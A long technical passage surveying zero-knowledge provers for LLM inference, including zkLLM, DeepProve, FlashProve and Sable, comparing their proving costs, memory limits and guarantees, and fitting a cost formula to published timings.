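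Polyhedra claims a rate of 0.8 million parameters per second for Expander, four orders of magnitude above any earlier figure. zkLLM contradicts this claim, since it had already reached 16 million by the same measure (13 billion divided by 803 seconds), with an input more than 30 times as long. The comparison is little evidence of which design is better, because zkLLM ran on a GPU and Expander on one core.

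The post also predicts a speedup of up to ten times from switching to arithmetic with smaller numbers. Xia and colleagues later tested Expander on a single transformer block. It took 9.3 seconds with the smaller numbers and a hash-based commitment, compared with about 14 seconds for the elliptic-curve versions, a speedup of about 1.5 times.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) deals with a far larger model, DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. To avoid fitting a whole matrix into one proof, its system, ZK-DeepSeek, cuts each matrix into short segments, proves each segment separately and merges the proofs in pairs until one is left. Each merged proof shows that the two proofs it combines are valid, so the final proof stays the same size however large the model is.

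Wang also reduces the number of conditions to prove for each matrix product, saving about as much as sumcheck does. The provider can prove the segments of the weight matrices once and reuse those proofs for every request. But the prover must generate a new proof for each merge, and the ability to handle 671 billion parameters in small pieces doesn't indicate the cost per token.

*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, August 2026) is also modular. It uses a separate proof for each type of operation in a model and combines them into a proof of the whole computation, so a developer can assemble a prover for a new model from existing parts. The prover and verifier don't need to exchange messages back and forth. Yang and colleagues say that OpenLLM outperforms earlier provers of whole models, but describe its efficiency as only "competitive" with protocols that require such exchanges.

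### Proving a whole reply at once

Proving each new token separately repeats nearly all the work. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token reply, the first proof covers 1,000 positions, the second 1,001 and the last 1,199. The 200 proofs together cover 219,900 positions, 183 times as many as a single pass over the finished text.

A server avoids this repetition by storing keys and values. A proof could do the same, but it would have to show that every read from this store returned the right value. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) consider that too computationally demanding. Recomputing the earlier tokens at each step instead would make the proof grow with the square of the text's length. DeepProve avoids both by proving only the finished sequence.

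Xia and colleagues measured this saving by testing DeepProve on an 80-gigabyte A100. They used Google's Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters and a 64-token prompt.

| Text proved | Proving time (seconds) | Seconds per reply token | Memory on the host machine (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 270 | – | 60 |
| Prompt and 32-token reply | 352 | 11.0 | 72 |
| Prompt and 128-token reply | 519 | 4.1 | 96 |
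| Prompt and 512-token reply | 1,319 | 2.6 | 254 |

Proving 512 tokens separately would take at least 512 × 270 seconds, or about 38 hours. The single proof took 22 minutes, but it needs more memory because the prover has to handle the intermediate values of the whole text at once. The provider also can't start proving the reply until it is complete.

In May 2026, Gailly and colleagues reported proving speeds of about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the small Gemma model, or 0.34 and 0.70 seconds per token, on single servers without GPUs. Verification took 1 to 3.7 seconds. They also reached 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines, which shortens the wait but does not by itself lower the cost of proving each token.

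The published speeds may leave out part of the work. Xia and colleagues repeated one of the tests, with 512 tokens of input to Gemma on 24 processor threads, and got 57.1 tokens a minute, close to the original 64. But their full time for what appears to be the same test was 1,615 seconds, or 19 tokens a minute. Two thirds of that time went into running the integer model to produce the witness, which DeepProve times separately, and the rate of 57.1 matches the remaining third. If Gailly and colleagues also left out this step, their other speeds would overstate how fast the whole process runs.

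Gailly and colleagues call DeepProve the first system to verify a full reply efficiently. They describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and say zkLLM covers only certain components, such as softmax, but Sun and colleagues say zkLLM proves the entire inference process. The two accounts of zkLLM are hard to reconcile, though the flaw in its code suggests that at least the public version is incomplete.

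The next table puts the main figures side by side. The cost per token for ZKML assumes the same 32-token input as for zkGPT.

| Prover and date of the figure | Model | Machine | Extent of the test | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML, re-run in 2025 | GPT-2 | 16-core server | Whole model, one pass | 126 |
| zkLLM, April 2024 | OPT-125M | A100 | Whole model, one pass | 0.036 |
| zkLLM, April 2024 | LLaMa-2-13B | A100 | Whole model, one pass | 0.39 |
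| zkLLM, re-run in November 2026 | LLaMA-2, 7 billion | A100 | One layer, multiplied by 32 | 0.75 |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | 16-core server | Whole model, one pass | 0.68 |
| Expander, undated | Llama-3 8B | One processor core | Company's figure for 65 tokens | 153 |
| DeepProve, May 2026 | GPT-2 | One server, no GPU | Whole model, full sequence | 0.34 |
| DeepProve, May 2026 | Gemma 3 270M | One server, no GPU | Whole model, full sequence | 0.70 |

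DeepProve's cost per token is nearly ten times zkLLM's for a model of about the same size. Much of that difference may come from the GPU, so the table does not show that zkLLM is the more efficient design. It does suggest that DeepProve's main advance was covering a whole reply in one proof, rather than lowering the cost per token.

DeepProve also did not work at zkLLM's scale. When Xia and colleagues tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model, it failed in every configuration, sometimes because it could not allocate enough memory. On a 40-gigabyte GPU, it could not finish committing to the small Gemma model, whose large vocabulary takes up much of the space.

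## What do the fastest provers of late 2026 cost?

By November 2026, the fastest provers needed between 2.5 and 6.3 GPU-hours per million tokens, down from 109 for zkLLM in 2024, and they worked on much larger models than zkLLM did. Speeds for models with more than 30 billion parameters have been published for three systems: FlashProve, Sable and a prover from the company Attestable.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) takes FlashProve's speed from a performance guide in its code repository. Solberg measured Sable's speed. Xia and colleagues list Attestable's speed, which they mark as coming from a vendor's blog post. In the table below, the GPU-hours are a million divided by the speed and then by 3,600. The dollar figures use the November rent of $3.10 an hour for an H100 and CoreWeave's $2.50 an hour for an RTX PRO 6000.

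| Prover | Model | GPU | Text proved in one run | Tokens per second | GPU-hours per million tokens | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | 111 | 2.50 | 7.74 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | One sequence of 4,096 tokens | 44.3 | 6.27 | 15.68 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | H100 | One sequence of about 16,000 tokens | 53 | 5.24 | 16.25 |

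For FlashProve and Sable, the speed counts every position the prover processes in the prompt and the reply, whether or not the proof checks it. FlashProve looks cheapest, but its default proof checks one token for every 1,024 positions, while Sable's checks the whole reply. Maverick also uses only about half as many parameters per token as Qwen2.5-32B. According to Solberg, the two provers take about the same time per active parameter. The table leaves out Song's FlashProve-Next, which took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

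### FlashProve: 400 billion parameters on one GPU

Anthropic announced FlashProve on November 2, 2026, with co-authors at EPFL, MIT, and StarkWare, a company that builds proof systems for blockchains. The prover uses a third-party release of Maverick that stores each weight in four bits. The model has 400.7 billion parameters and uses 16.15 billion of them for each token. The four-bit weights take up about 200 gigabytes, two and a half times the memory of the H100 that runs the prover.

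FlashProve first replaces the model with an integer version that uses tables for the non-linear functions. It then builds an interactive oracle proof, in which the prover's messages are long lists of numbers and the verifier reads only a few entries of each. A few entries are enough because the prover extends every list with a Reed-Solomon code before committing to it. The code treats the list as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial at more points than there are coefficients. For example, the list (3, 2) stands for 3 + 2x, which has the values 3, 5, 7 and 9 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. If a cheating prover changes the 2 to a 1, the values become 3, 4, 5 and 6. Three of the four values differ, so a verifier that reads one at random has a three-in-four chance of catching the change.

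The same polynomials can hide the weights. Suppose the secret is 7. The prover picks a random number r and commits to values of 7 + rx at points other than zero. Opening the value at x = 1 reveals only 7 + r, which could be any number. Opening a second value would reveal both r and the secret. One random number protects against one opening, and more random numbers protect against more openings. This is presumably why FlashProve's commitment covers only a limited number of batches.

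The construction needs only hash functions, not elliptic curves. According to Razzaq, Anthropic expects it to withstand quantum computers, which could break proofs based on elliptic curves.

Three design choices account for much of the speed:

- **Active parameters.** The prover's work grows with the 16 billion parameters a token uses and not with all 400 billion. A dense model of Maverick's size would cost far more to prove.
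- **Batches.** The prover waits until the replies exist, then proves many requests together in one pass, much as a server reads prompts.
- **Streaming.** Because the weights pass through the GPU a layer at a time, a single 80-gigabyte card is enough.

Proving a batch of 24 windows of 1,024 tokens each takes 221 to 226 seconds, or about 9.2 seconds of GPU time and 0.8 cents per window. Proving one window alone takes 59 seconds and costs 5.1 cents, at a rate of only 17.4 tokens a second. Batching saves time because some of the work, such as moving the weights through the GPU, is nearly the same for one window as for 24. A batch of 64 reaches 123 tokens a second, but according to the performance guide, that size is unreliable on 80-gigabyte cards.

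The low price comes with a delay. A customer whose request goes into a batch of 24 waits nearly four minutes for the proof, plus the time the provider takes to fill the batch. The one-time commitment to the weights adds little to the cost, since it uses 39 minutes of H100 time, or about $2.

### What a FlashProve proof checks

A default FlashProve proof takes a window of 1,024 tokens as input and proves only the model's greedy choice of the next token. It doesn't prove that the model wrote any of the tokens in the window.

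The 111 tokens per second is therefore the speed at which FlashProve reads text. Under the default policy, a batch of 24 windows yields 24 checked tokens, one for every 9.2 seconds of GPU time. A million checked tokens would take about 2,560 GPU-hours (1,024 × 2.50) and cost about $7,900. zkLLM also proved the scores for one new token per pass, so it is fairer to compare its 803 seconds for LLaMa-2-13B with the 9.2 seconds. FlashProve is still 87 times as fast, although its window is half as long and its GPU is newer.

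A one-token proof is useful only if the provider cannot predict which token it will have to prove. Otherwise, the provider could run the advertised model for that token and a cheaper one for the rest. Whoever checks the service should therefore choose the token after seeing the reply. The service would also have to always pick the model's top token (greedy decoding), because a token drawn at random is often not the top one, and an honest provider could not prove it.

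According to Solberg, the optional policy for whole replies uses a looser test than requiring every token to be the greedy choice. A reply from the original model would almost never pass the strict test, because FlashProve's integer version disagrees with the 16-bit model's greedy choice at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, if disagreements were independent, a 200-token reply would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of agreeing at every position.

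The looser test accepts the honest reply, but it may also accept others, because a smaller model often picks words that a larger one rates highly. The further below the top choice a token is allowed to fall, the less a passed test proves. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes for the shorter reply.

Checking a whole reply costs a customer far more under the default policy than under the optional one. For example, an 800-token prompt and a 200-token reply fit together in one window. Proving each reply token separately under the default policy would take 200 windows, or 31 minutes of GPU time, and cost $1.59. The optional policy needs one window, which would cost 0.8 cents if it takes about as long as a default proof.

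Razzaq lists four uses that Anthropic has in mind, and they do not all need the same policy. A regulator who wants to confirm that a data center runs only approved models, or that its chips are serving a model at all, might need only one-token checks at positions the regulator picks. Such checks might also be enough for a laboratory looking for tampering on its own servers, though they could miss tampering that affected only a few replies. Showing that a particular text came from a particular model requires checking every token.

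### How far to trust the FlashProve code

In zkLLM's public code, a prover could swap the weights and still pass. The FlashProve team tried to rule out such errors by writing the protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The Lean proofs cover soundness (a false statement almost never passes), completeness (an honest proof passes) and zero knowledge.

The team also released two verifiers, one in C++ for everyday use and a slow reference verifier in Lean. A proof checked in Lean shows that the reference verifier accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. Both verifiers gave the same result on every test proof.

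Pogorelec reports that Anthropic warned the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match exactly. Someone still has to check that the Lean statements mean what they should, and the release includes a visualizer to help.

Nobody has formally verified the prover itself. This creates little risk that customers will be cheated, because a faulty prover cannot get a false statement past a sound verifier. The risk is greater for the provider, because the secrecy of its weights depends on the prover adding its random numbers correctly.

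### Sable: every token of a reply, exactly

Sable, from the company MoonMath.ai, proves a 4,096-token sequence through all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, which costs 6.4 cents at $2.50 an hour. A 3,585-token prompt with a 512-token reply fills the 4,096 positions, and the proof checks all 512 reply tokens.

Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. The newer GPU accounts for some of the speedup, but most of Sable's design is meant to avoid the work that slowed earlier provers.

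Checking every reply token adds little to the prover's work. Under greedy decoding, Sable compares the chosen token's score with the score of every entry in the vocabulary, which takes 152,064 lookups per reply token. Proving a 16,384-token sequence takes about 7 × 10^11 lookups, or 43 million per position, so the comparison accounts for less than half a percent of them. If FlashProve has similar proportions, its optional policy should take little more work than its default.

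Sable also proves random sampling. The integer model gives the top token a weight of 4,096 and every other token a smaller whole number that reflects its probability. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with weights 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024, for a total of 7,168. Their ranges, in order, are 0 to 4,095, 4,096 to 6,143 and 6,144 to 7,167. The seed determines a number between 0 and 1, say 0.7. Multiplying it by the total and rounding down gives 5,017, so the model must output the second token. The prover shows that each weight is correct and that 5,017 lies in the range of the token the customer received. Tokens less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the top one get a weight of zero, so the integer model never outputs them.

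The client's random number helps set the seed, but a provider could still cheat a little by refusing to answer until the number produces a reply it likes. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals. Under greedy decoding, the client's number has no effect, and a provider can reuse a stored proof for a common prompt at no further cost.

The client must also see everything the model read. Many services put hidden instructions before the user's prompt, and a provider that uses Sable has to disclose them, because a proof for the longer text does not match the text the client knows.

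### Why a 31-bit prime is fast

Sable does its arithmetic modulo the prime 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, about 2.1 billion, so each number fits into one 32-bit machine word. Numbers in zkLLM take about 256 bits, or eight words, and multiplying two of them requires 64 single-word products before modular reduction, compared with one in Sable. Sable's smaller numbers also take an eighth of the memory, so its witness for 16,384 tokens fills 2.4 terabytes instead of the 19 it would fill at 256 bits per number.

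FlashProve uses a mid-sized, 64-bit prime. Each multiplication requires four word products, but the prime is billions of times larger than the sums inside a transformer.

A 31-bit prime is too small for the verifier's random challenges, because a cheating prover would have a real chance of guessing one. Sable therefore uses four numbers modulo the prime for each challenge that tests the model's computation, and eight for each that tests the commitments. Four numbers give about 2^124 possibilities, but multiplying two such challenges takes up to 16 word products.

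The prover keeps the model's own values as single numbers for as long as it can. Each round of sumcheck halves the data, so a list of 1,024 entries shrinks to 512, then 256, and so on, for a total of 2,046 entries across all rounds. Sable runs the first round, which is about half of that total, on single numbers and uses the larger ones only afterward.

At every rounding step, Sable must also stop values from wrapping around. Suppose the prime were 127 and the model had to divide 100 by 8 and round, which gives 13 when halves round up. The prover supplies 13, and a lookup confirms that 100 + 4 − 8 × 13, which is 0, is between 0 and 7. But the false answer 28 would also pass, because 100 + 4 − 8 × 28 = −120, which is the same as 7 modulo 127. A second lookup prevents this by requiring the answer to be less than 16.

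For this reason, each rounded number in Sable requires at least two lookups. During development, before one of these limits was in place, a random search found false values that the checks would have accepted.

The lookup argument has a similar weakness. It catches a false pair because the pair leaves a fraction that nothing cancels. Modulo 11, however, eleven copies of the same false pair add up to eleven times the fraction, which is zero, so a prover could hide a false pair by using it eleven times. With Sable's prime, the prover would need 2.1 billion copies, but a 16,384-token proof makes more than 300 times that many lookups. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2^30, about 1.1 billion, and checks each group against the table separately.

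With these measures, Solberg bounds the proof's soundness error at 2^−103. Thirty of the 103 bits come from a computational puzzle the prover must solve before it learns which positions the verifier will inspect.

### Proving a model one layer at a time

Sable goes through the model twice because the verifier's challenges must depend on everything the prover has committed to. If the prover knew the challenges for the first layer before committing to the last, it could choose later values to fit those challenges.

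1. **Forward.** The prover runs the integer model from the first layer to the last. For each layer it computes all the intermediate values, commits to them and throws them away. It keeps only the rows of numbers that pass from one layer to the next.
2. **Backward.** Once all the commitments exist, the prover derives the challenges and starts again from the output. It recomputes each layer's intermediate values from the saved input, proves the layer and moves to the one before.

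For 16,384 tokens, each layer's saved input rows contain 16,384 × 5,120 numbers, or 336 megabytes at four bytes each. The rows for all 64 layers total about 21 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the full witness. The GPU works on the witness one layer at a time, and each layer's part averages about 38 gigabytes. Running the model a second time is much faster than moving terabytes to slower memory and back.

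Opening the commitments could undo this saving, because a single proof at the end has to cover every layer's values. To produce that proof directly, the prover would have to rebuild the whole witness twice more. Sable instead uses random multipliers to merge each layer's values into a few lists while the values are still on the GPU. It stores the lists in the host's memory and uses them for the final proof.

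Smaller delays also add up. A proof requires about a million challenges, and the prover must wait for each one before continuing. Sable computes them on the GPU to avoid waiting for the main processor. It also records the GPU instructions for one middle layer and replays them for the other identical layers.

The fast prover does not provide secrecy, so Solberg intends the current version for open models and for auditors who can handle a proof of more than 100 megabytes. A proof that covers several sequences also reveals some of each sequence's internal values, and the verifier needs every prompt and reply to check it. A provider therefore cannot cut costs by combining requests from different customers unless the auditor checking the proof has access to all of them.

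Sable can also fail on unusual inputs. If an intermediate value leaves the range the integer model allows, the model has no defined output and the prover stops. If the model is open, a client can rerun it to confirm that the failure was real.

The prover, the verifier and the scripts for the measurements are public, so anyone with the same GPU can repeat the 92.5-second test.

### Attestable: a speed without a published method

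Attestable's 53 tokens per second is the vendor's own figure. Xia and colleagues list it for Google's Gemma 4 31B, with a single sequence on one H100 and proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 megabytes. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the sequence had about 16,000 tokens and the company labels its benchmarks "alpha". At 53 tokens per second, 16,384 tokens would take 309 seconds and cost about 27 cents.

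According to noze, as of August 12, 2026, Attestable had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the test. Attestable also had not said which proof system it uses, so outsiders could not judge whether a false statement might pass. Xia and colleagues could find the flaw in zkLLM's code only because that code was public.

The speed itself is plausible. Sable proves 16,384 tokens through a model of similar size in 398 seconds, or 41 tokens a second, on a different GPU. Gemma 4 should also be easier to prove at this length because, according to Vultr's *Gemma 4 31B IT*, each token in some of its layers attends only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. Over 16,384 tokens, such a layer has about 16 million pairs of tokens per attention head, compared with 134 million in an ordinary layer.

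Attention makes up about half of Sable's work at this length. If every layer had Gemma's short window, attention would take about an eighth as much work, and Sable's time would fall from 398 seconds to about 223, raising its speed from 41 tokens a second to about 73. Gemma 4 keeps full attention in its other layers, so a prover as efficient as Sable would prove between 41 and 73 tokens a second. Attestable's 53 is within that range, so it does not require a better method than Sable's.

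noze also warns against measuring progress by comparing this figure with the 150 seconds per token reported for Llama-3 8B on a single processor core.

### What each proof guarantees

A provider with a closed model that samples its replies cannot yet get a full proof from either public system. FlashProve would keep the provider's weights secret, but it would not check the sampling and it stops at 1,024 tokens. Sable would check the sampling over much longer texts but would reveal the weights. Neither system's measurements show how much the costs above would change if Sable added secrecy, or if FlashProve added sampling and longer contexts.

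| Proof | Are the weights secret? | Tokens checked | Is sampling checked? | Longest sequence reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, default | Yes | One, the greedy choice after the window | No | 1,024 tokens |
| FlashProve, optional policy | Yes | Every token of a stored reply, with a looser test | No | 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | No | Every reply token, and whether the reply ends where it should | Yes | 16,384 tokens |
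| Attestable | Xia and colleagues list it as zero-knowledge, but outsiders cannot check | Unclear | Unclear | About 16,000 tokens |

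## Why does the proving cost per token vary?

Sable's figure of 6.27 GPU-hours per million tokens is for proving a single sequence of 4,096 tokens. On the same GPU and with the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, proving takes 4.29 GPU-hours per million tokens when one proof covers four such sequences, and 6.74 for a single sequence of 16,384 tokens.

The proving cost depends on the number of tokens and how they are divided into sequences, not on the content of the text. Solberg proved a sequence of ordinary English in 92.3 seconds and one of random tokens in 92.5, because the prover checks every intermediate value regardless of what that value is. Switching from greedy choice to random sampling added 304 lookups to a total of 108 billion.

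### Fixed, linear and quadratic costs

Some of the work is the same for every proof, such as opening the commitment to the weights and processing the lookup tables. Most of the rest grows in proportion to the number of tokens, since every token goes through the same layers. Attention grows with the square of a sequence's length, because each token attends to all the earlier ones. This suggests a simple formula:

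time = a + b × (number of tokens) + c × (sum of the squared sequence lengths)

Jobs with the same number of tokens can differ in the last term. Tokens in different sequences do not attend to each other, so the sum of squared sequence lengths is four times as large for one sequence of 16,384 tokens as for four sequences of 4,096.

Solberg's three timings are enough to find a, b and c. Counting tokens in blocks of 4,096 keeps the numbers small:

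- One sequence of 4,096 tokens: a + b + c = 92.5 seconds
- Four sequences of 4,096 tokens: a + 4b + 4c = 253.1 seconds
- One sequence of 16,384 tokens: a + 4b + 16c = 397.5 seconds

Subtracting the second line from the third gives 12c = 144.4, so c is 12.0 seconds. Subtracting the first from the second gives 3b + 3c = 160.6, so b is 41.5 seconds. That leaves 39.0 seconds for a.

| Job | Fixed (seconds) | Linear (seconds) | Quadratic (seconds) | Total (seconds) | Milliseconds per token |
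|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 4,096 tokens | 39.0 | 41.5 | 12.0 | 92.5 | 22.6 |
| 4 × 4,096 tokens | 39.0 | 166.0 | 48.1 | 253.1 | 15.4 |
| 1 × 16,384 tokens | 39.0 | 166.0 | 192.5 | 397.5 | 24.3 |

Proving four short sequences takes only 2.74 times as long as proving one because the prover does the fixed work once. Proving the long sequence takes 1.57 times as long as proving the four short ones, entirely because of attention.

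The first and last jobs take nearly the same proving time per token, but only by coincidence. Per token, the longer sequence saves 7.1 milliseconds by spreading the fixed work over more tokens, but its attention adds 8.8 milliseconds. According to the formula, proving time per token is lowest for a single sequence of about 7,400 tokens. Beyond about 14,000 tokens, attention takes longer than all the linear work.

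A formula with three unknowns can fit three timings exactly, so the fit alone is no evidence for the formula. The number of lookups provides one check. Sable makes 108, 431 and 720 billion lookups in the three jobs, and the same subtraction shows that attention accounts for just over half of the lookups in the long sequence. This is close to the 48% of the time that attention takes according to the formula.

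### What takes up the fixed 39 seconds

In the shortest job, the weights make up 34 billion of the 117 billion numbers that the commitments cover, and the prover has to open all of them. Even so, the arithmetic on the weights seems to take only a small part of the 39 seconds.

Before writing the prover, Solberg estimated its speed by counting operations and using the GPU's specifications to calculate how long they would take. The estimates were 37.7, 146.4 and 254.2 seconds for the three jobs. Solving the same equations with these numbers gives a fixed time of only about 1.5 seconds. The estimates leave out the time the GPU spends waiting, and they were furthest off for the shortest job.

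Solberg's profiles of eight-layer proofs also support this. The GPU was idle for about 21% of the time with one short sequence and 9% with the long one. Each layer needs about 3,800 very small sumcheck rounds, and each takes 12 to 18 microseconds however little data it handles. Replaying recorded GPU instructions cut 27 seconds from the shortest job but only six from the longest.

Much of the fixed proving time therefore depends on the software, and it may keep falling. The time spent on attention is harder to reduce. Attention accounts for about 144 of the 254 seconds estimated for the long sequence, even assuming no waiting.

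### Short requests and batches

Proving time per token is higher for short requests because part of the time is fixed for each proof. For a 1,000-token prompt with a 200-token reply, the formula gives about 52 seconds, or 43 milliseconds per token, nearly twice the time per token at 4,096 tokens. Proving thirteen such requests together would take about 210 seconds, or 16 seconds each. These figures are rough because they extend the formula to requests shorter than those Solberg timed.

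However, batching can't reduce the proving time below 13.1 milliseconds per token, because each additional sequence of 4,096 tokens adds 53.5 seconds. Four sequences already bring it down to 15.4 milliseconds, and the prover runs out of memory before it gets much lower. In Solberg's tests, the 96-gigabyte GPU ran out of memory on a proof of eight such sequences, and also on a proof of one sequence of 32,000 tokens.

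FlashProve allows a fairer test of the formula, because Razzaq lists speeds for three batch sizes and only two are needed to fit it. All of its windows are the same length, so the proving time should be a fixed amount plus a constant amount per window. One window takes 58.8 seconds and 24 take 221, so each extra window adds 7.05 seconds and the fixed part is 51.8 seconds. The formula therefore predicts 503 seconds for a batch of 64. The listed speed of 123.31 tokens a second gives 531 seconds, about 6% more.

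The fixed part makes up 88% of the time for a single window and 23% for a batch of 24. Going from one window to 24 therefore makes FlashProve more than six times as fast per token, while going from 24 to 64 makes it only 11% faster.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B have almost the same number of parameters, but the second is a mixture of experts that uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token. Solberg's timings with Sable show that the second model is faster to prove, but by much less than the roughly tenfold difference there would be if proving time were proportional to active parameters.

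| Job | Qwen3-32B, dense (seconds) | Qwen3-30B-A3B, mixture of experts (seconds) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 4,096 tokens | 121.8 | 84.7 | 30% |
| 4 × 4,096 tokens | 485.7 | 181.9 | 63% |
| 1 × 16,384 tokens | 668.7 | 265.7 | 60% |

The saving in the first row is small mainly because of fixed work. The proof covers only the experts used by at least one token, but it still has to bind all 30.5 billion weights through the commitment. By the formula, this model's fixed work takes about 52 of the 84.7 seconds.

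The work of proving attention doesn't depend on the number of experts either. Attention takes less work to prove in Qwen3-30B-A3B only because that model has half as many attention heads per layer and three quarters as many layers, so it has three eighths as many pairs of tokens to prove.

The width of the model also matters, because most of the prover's work goes into handling intermediate values. In Qwen3-32B, each token's row has 5,120 numbers, so multiplying the row by a matrix uses 5,120 weights to produce each value. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it uses 2,048. The prover has to round and check every value, so the narrower model needs more proving work for each parameter it uses. Overall, Qwen3-30B-A3B needs about a third as many lookups as the dense Qwen3-32B, although it uses only a tenth as many parameters.

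The 63% saving in the second row is probably too high. Four sequences through Qwen3-32B took 3.99 times as long as one, which would mean a fixed overhead of only half a second. That seems too short for a model so similar to Qwen2.5-32B. The prover ran without recorded GPU instructions because they no longer fit in memory at this size, but they had saved only 4% with Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg attributes part of the slowdown to the model's larger attention and did not find the cause of the rest. If four sequences had taken 2.74 times as long as one, as with Qwen2.5-32B, the saving would have been about 45%.

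Solberg calculates that FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per active parameter per token to prove its mixture-of-experts model, compared with 3.36 to 6.27 for Sable on Qwen3-30B-A3B. To explain the difference, Solberg points to attention, which is a small part of the work in a 1,024-token window, and to the time spent committing to weights that a token does not use.

The formula suggests that neither the fixed cost nor the sequence length explains much of the gap. Without the fixed cost, and with Sable's attention scaled down to 1,024 tokens, an extra token takes 6.9 milliseconds in FlashProve and 6.6 in Sable, even though Maverick uses about five times as many parameters for that token. Wider layers presumably help explain why the times are so close.

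Unused weights should put FlashProve at a disadvantage, because its model, Maverick, has 25 parameters for every active one, compared with nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B. But both provers have a fixed proving time of about 52 seconds, even though FlashProve has to bind 13 times as many weights. The provers ran on different GPUs, but Solberg estimates that the two cards perform about equally for this work. FlashProve must therefore take far less time per weight, even though it also keeps the weights secret.

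The number of active parameters is a poor guide to the cost of proving a new model's output. A better forecast would also use the model's width, its number of layers and attention heads, and the length of the text.

### How the largest cost shifts with length

Xia and colleagues measured how long each step takes in six provers. In zkLLM, the step that took the most time changed when they doubled the input. With 1,024 tokens, opening commitments took 35.9% of the time for one layer and generating the witness took about 32%. With 2,048 tokens, generating the witness took 44.0% and opening commitments took 25.5%.

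Converted to seconds, these shares strongly suggest that the time for openings is fixed and the time for the witness grows linearly with length. Openings took about 12.1 seconds at the shorter length (35.9% of 33.6) and 12.2 at the longer (25.5% of 47.8), while the witness went from roughly 11 seconds to 21. These timings come from the public code with the flaw described earlier, so a complete proof might divide its time differently.

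VeriLoRA, a prover for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), provides clearer evidence. It proves low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each proof therefore has to open the same large set of fixed weights, as a proof of inference does.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, opening the weights took about 11.5 seconds at every input length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the time to open the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. Openings took the largest share of the proving time at 64 tokens (46.7%), but lookups took longer than openings at 2,048 tokens.

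Opening the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model took 12.4 seconds, only 8% longer than for a model with just over half as many weights. A whole proof took 327 seconds for 2,048 tokens and, based on the published shares, about 45 seconds for 64 tokens. Proving 32 times as many tokens therefore took only about seven times as long, and the time per token fell from 0.70 seconds to 0.16.

Other provers spend their time quite differently:

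- **Expander** spent 80% to 85% of its time on sumchecks when proving one transformer block, and at most 5.5% on commitments and openings.
- **ZKTorch**, which does not use sumcheck, spent 56.3% on commitments when proving a feed-forward block.
- **DeepProve** spent 18% to 25% on commitments and 5% to 9% on openings when running on a GPU. Its timers could not separate much of the remaining work.

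A chip that sped up one of these operations would help some provers a lot and others hardly at all. If commitments took no time, ZKTorch would take less than half as long, while Expander would take almost as long as it does now.

Moving data took at most 8% of the time wherever Xia and colleagues could measure it. Running out of memory was a bigger problem. The 13-billion-parameter fine-tuning proof needed 45 gigabytes at 2,048 tokens, so it could not run on a 40-gigabyte GPU.

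### Fewer bits save less than expected

In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) modified DeepProve so that they could set the precision of the weights, the intermediate values and the lookup tables separately. Proving costs did not fall in proportion when they used fewer bits or smaller tables. When serving a model, by contrast, halving the bits per weight can nearly halve the cost.

The likely reason is that a number in a proof takes up the same space whether it stands for a 4-bit or a 16-bit value. The number of lookups doesn't change either. A smaller table saves work only on the table's side of the lookup argument, and that side can be tiny. Sable's table has 67 million rows, while its shortest job has 108 billion lookups.

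Converting the model to integers can make proving much faster. Yoon and colleagues found that imitating floating-point arithmetic inside the proof could make proving more than 1,200 times slower.

Since cutting precision saves so little, it may be more useful to look at where to add it. Across nine language models, Yoon and colleagues found that coarse intermediate values harmed accuracy much more than coarse weights, and that coarse tables could harm it most. In several large models, the problem was the table for one over the square root, which the model uses to rescale each row of numbers. Making that table more precise brought accuracy almost back to normal. This should add little work to the proof, since the model needs the function only once each time it rescales a row of thousands of entries.

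Solberg found a different weak point in Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the precision of the queries and keys from which attention computes its scores. Using 12 bits for them instead of 8 removed 37% of the gap in perplexity between the integer model and the original, while more precise versions of softmax and SiLU did not help. Sable cannot yet prove the 12-bit version. But on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Solberg removed 53% of the gap just by changing how the scaling is divided between queries and keys, which added no work to the proof.

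### The one-time cost of committing to a model

All the times above exclude the initial commitment to the weights, which took 986 seconds for zkLLM's largest LLaMa-2 model and 2,324 seconds for FlashProve. Xia and colleagues measured 295 to 460 seconds of setup for the small Gemma model in DeepProve, longer than the 270 seconds needed to prove a 64-token prompt.

For a busy service, FlashProve's commitment adds negligible GPU time per request. It can be used for up to 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, it adds 0.14 milliseconds to a request that takes 9.2 seconds to prove. If the provider proved each request alone, the commitment would add only 3.4 milliseconds.

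One H100 running full batches continuously would take almost five years to use up a commitment. A thousand would take about 42 hours, so a large provider would have to commit again about every two days.

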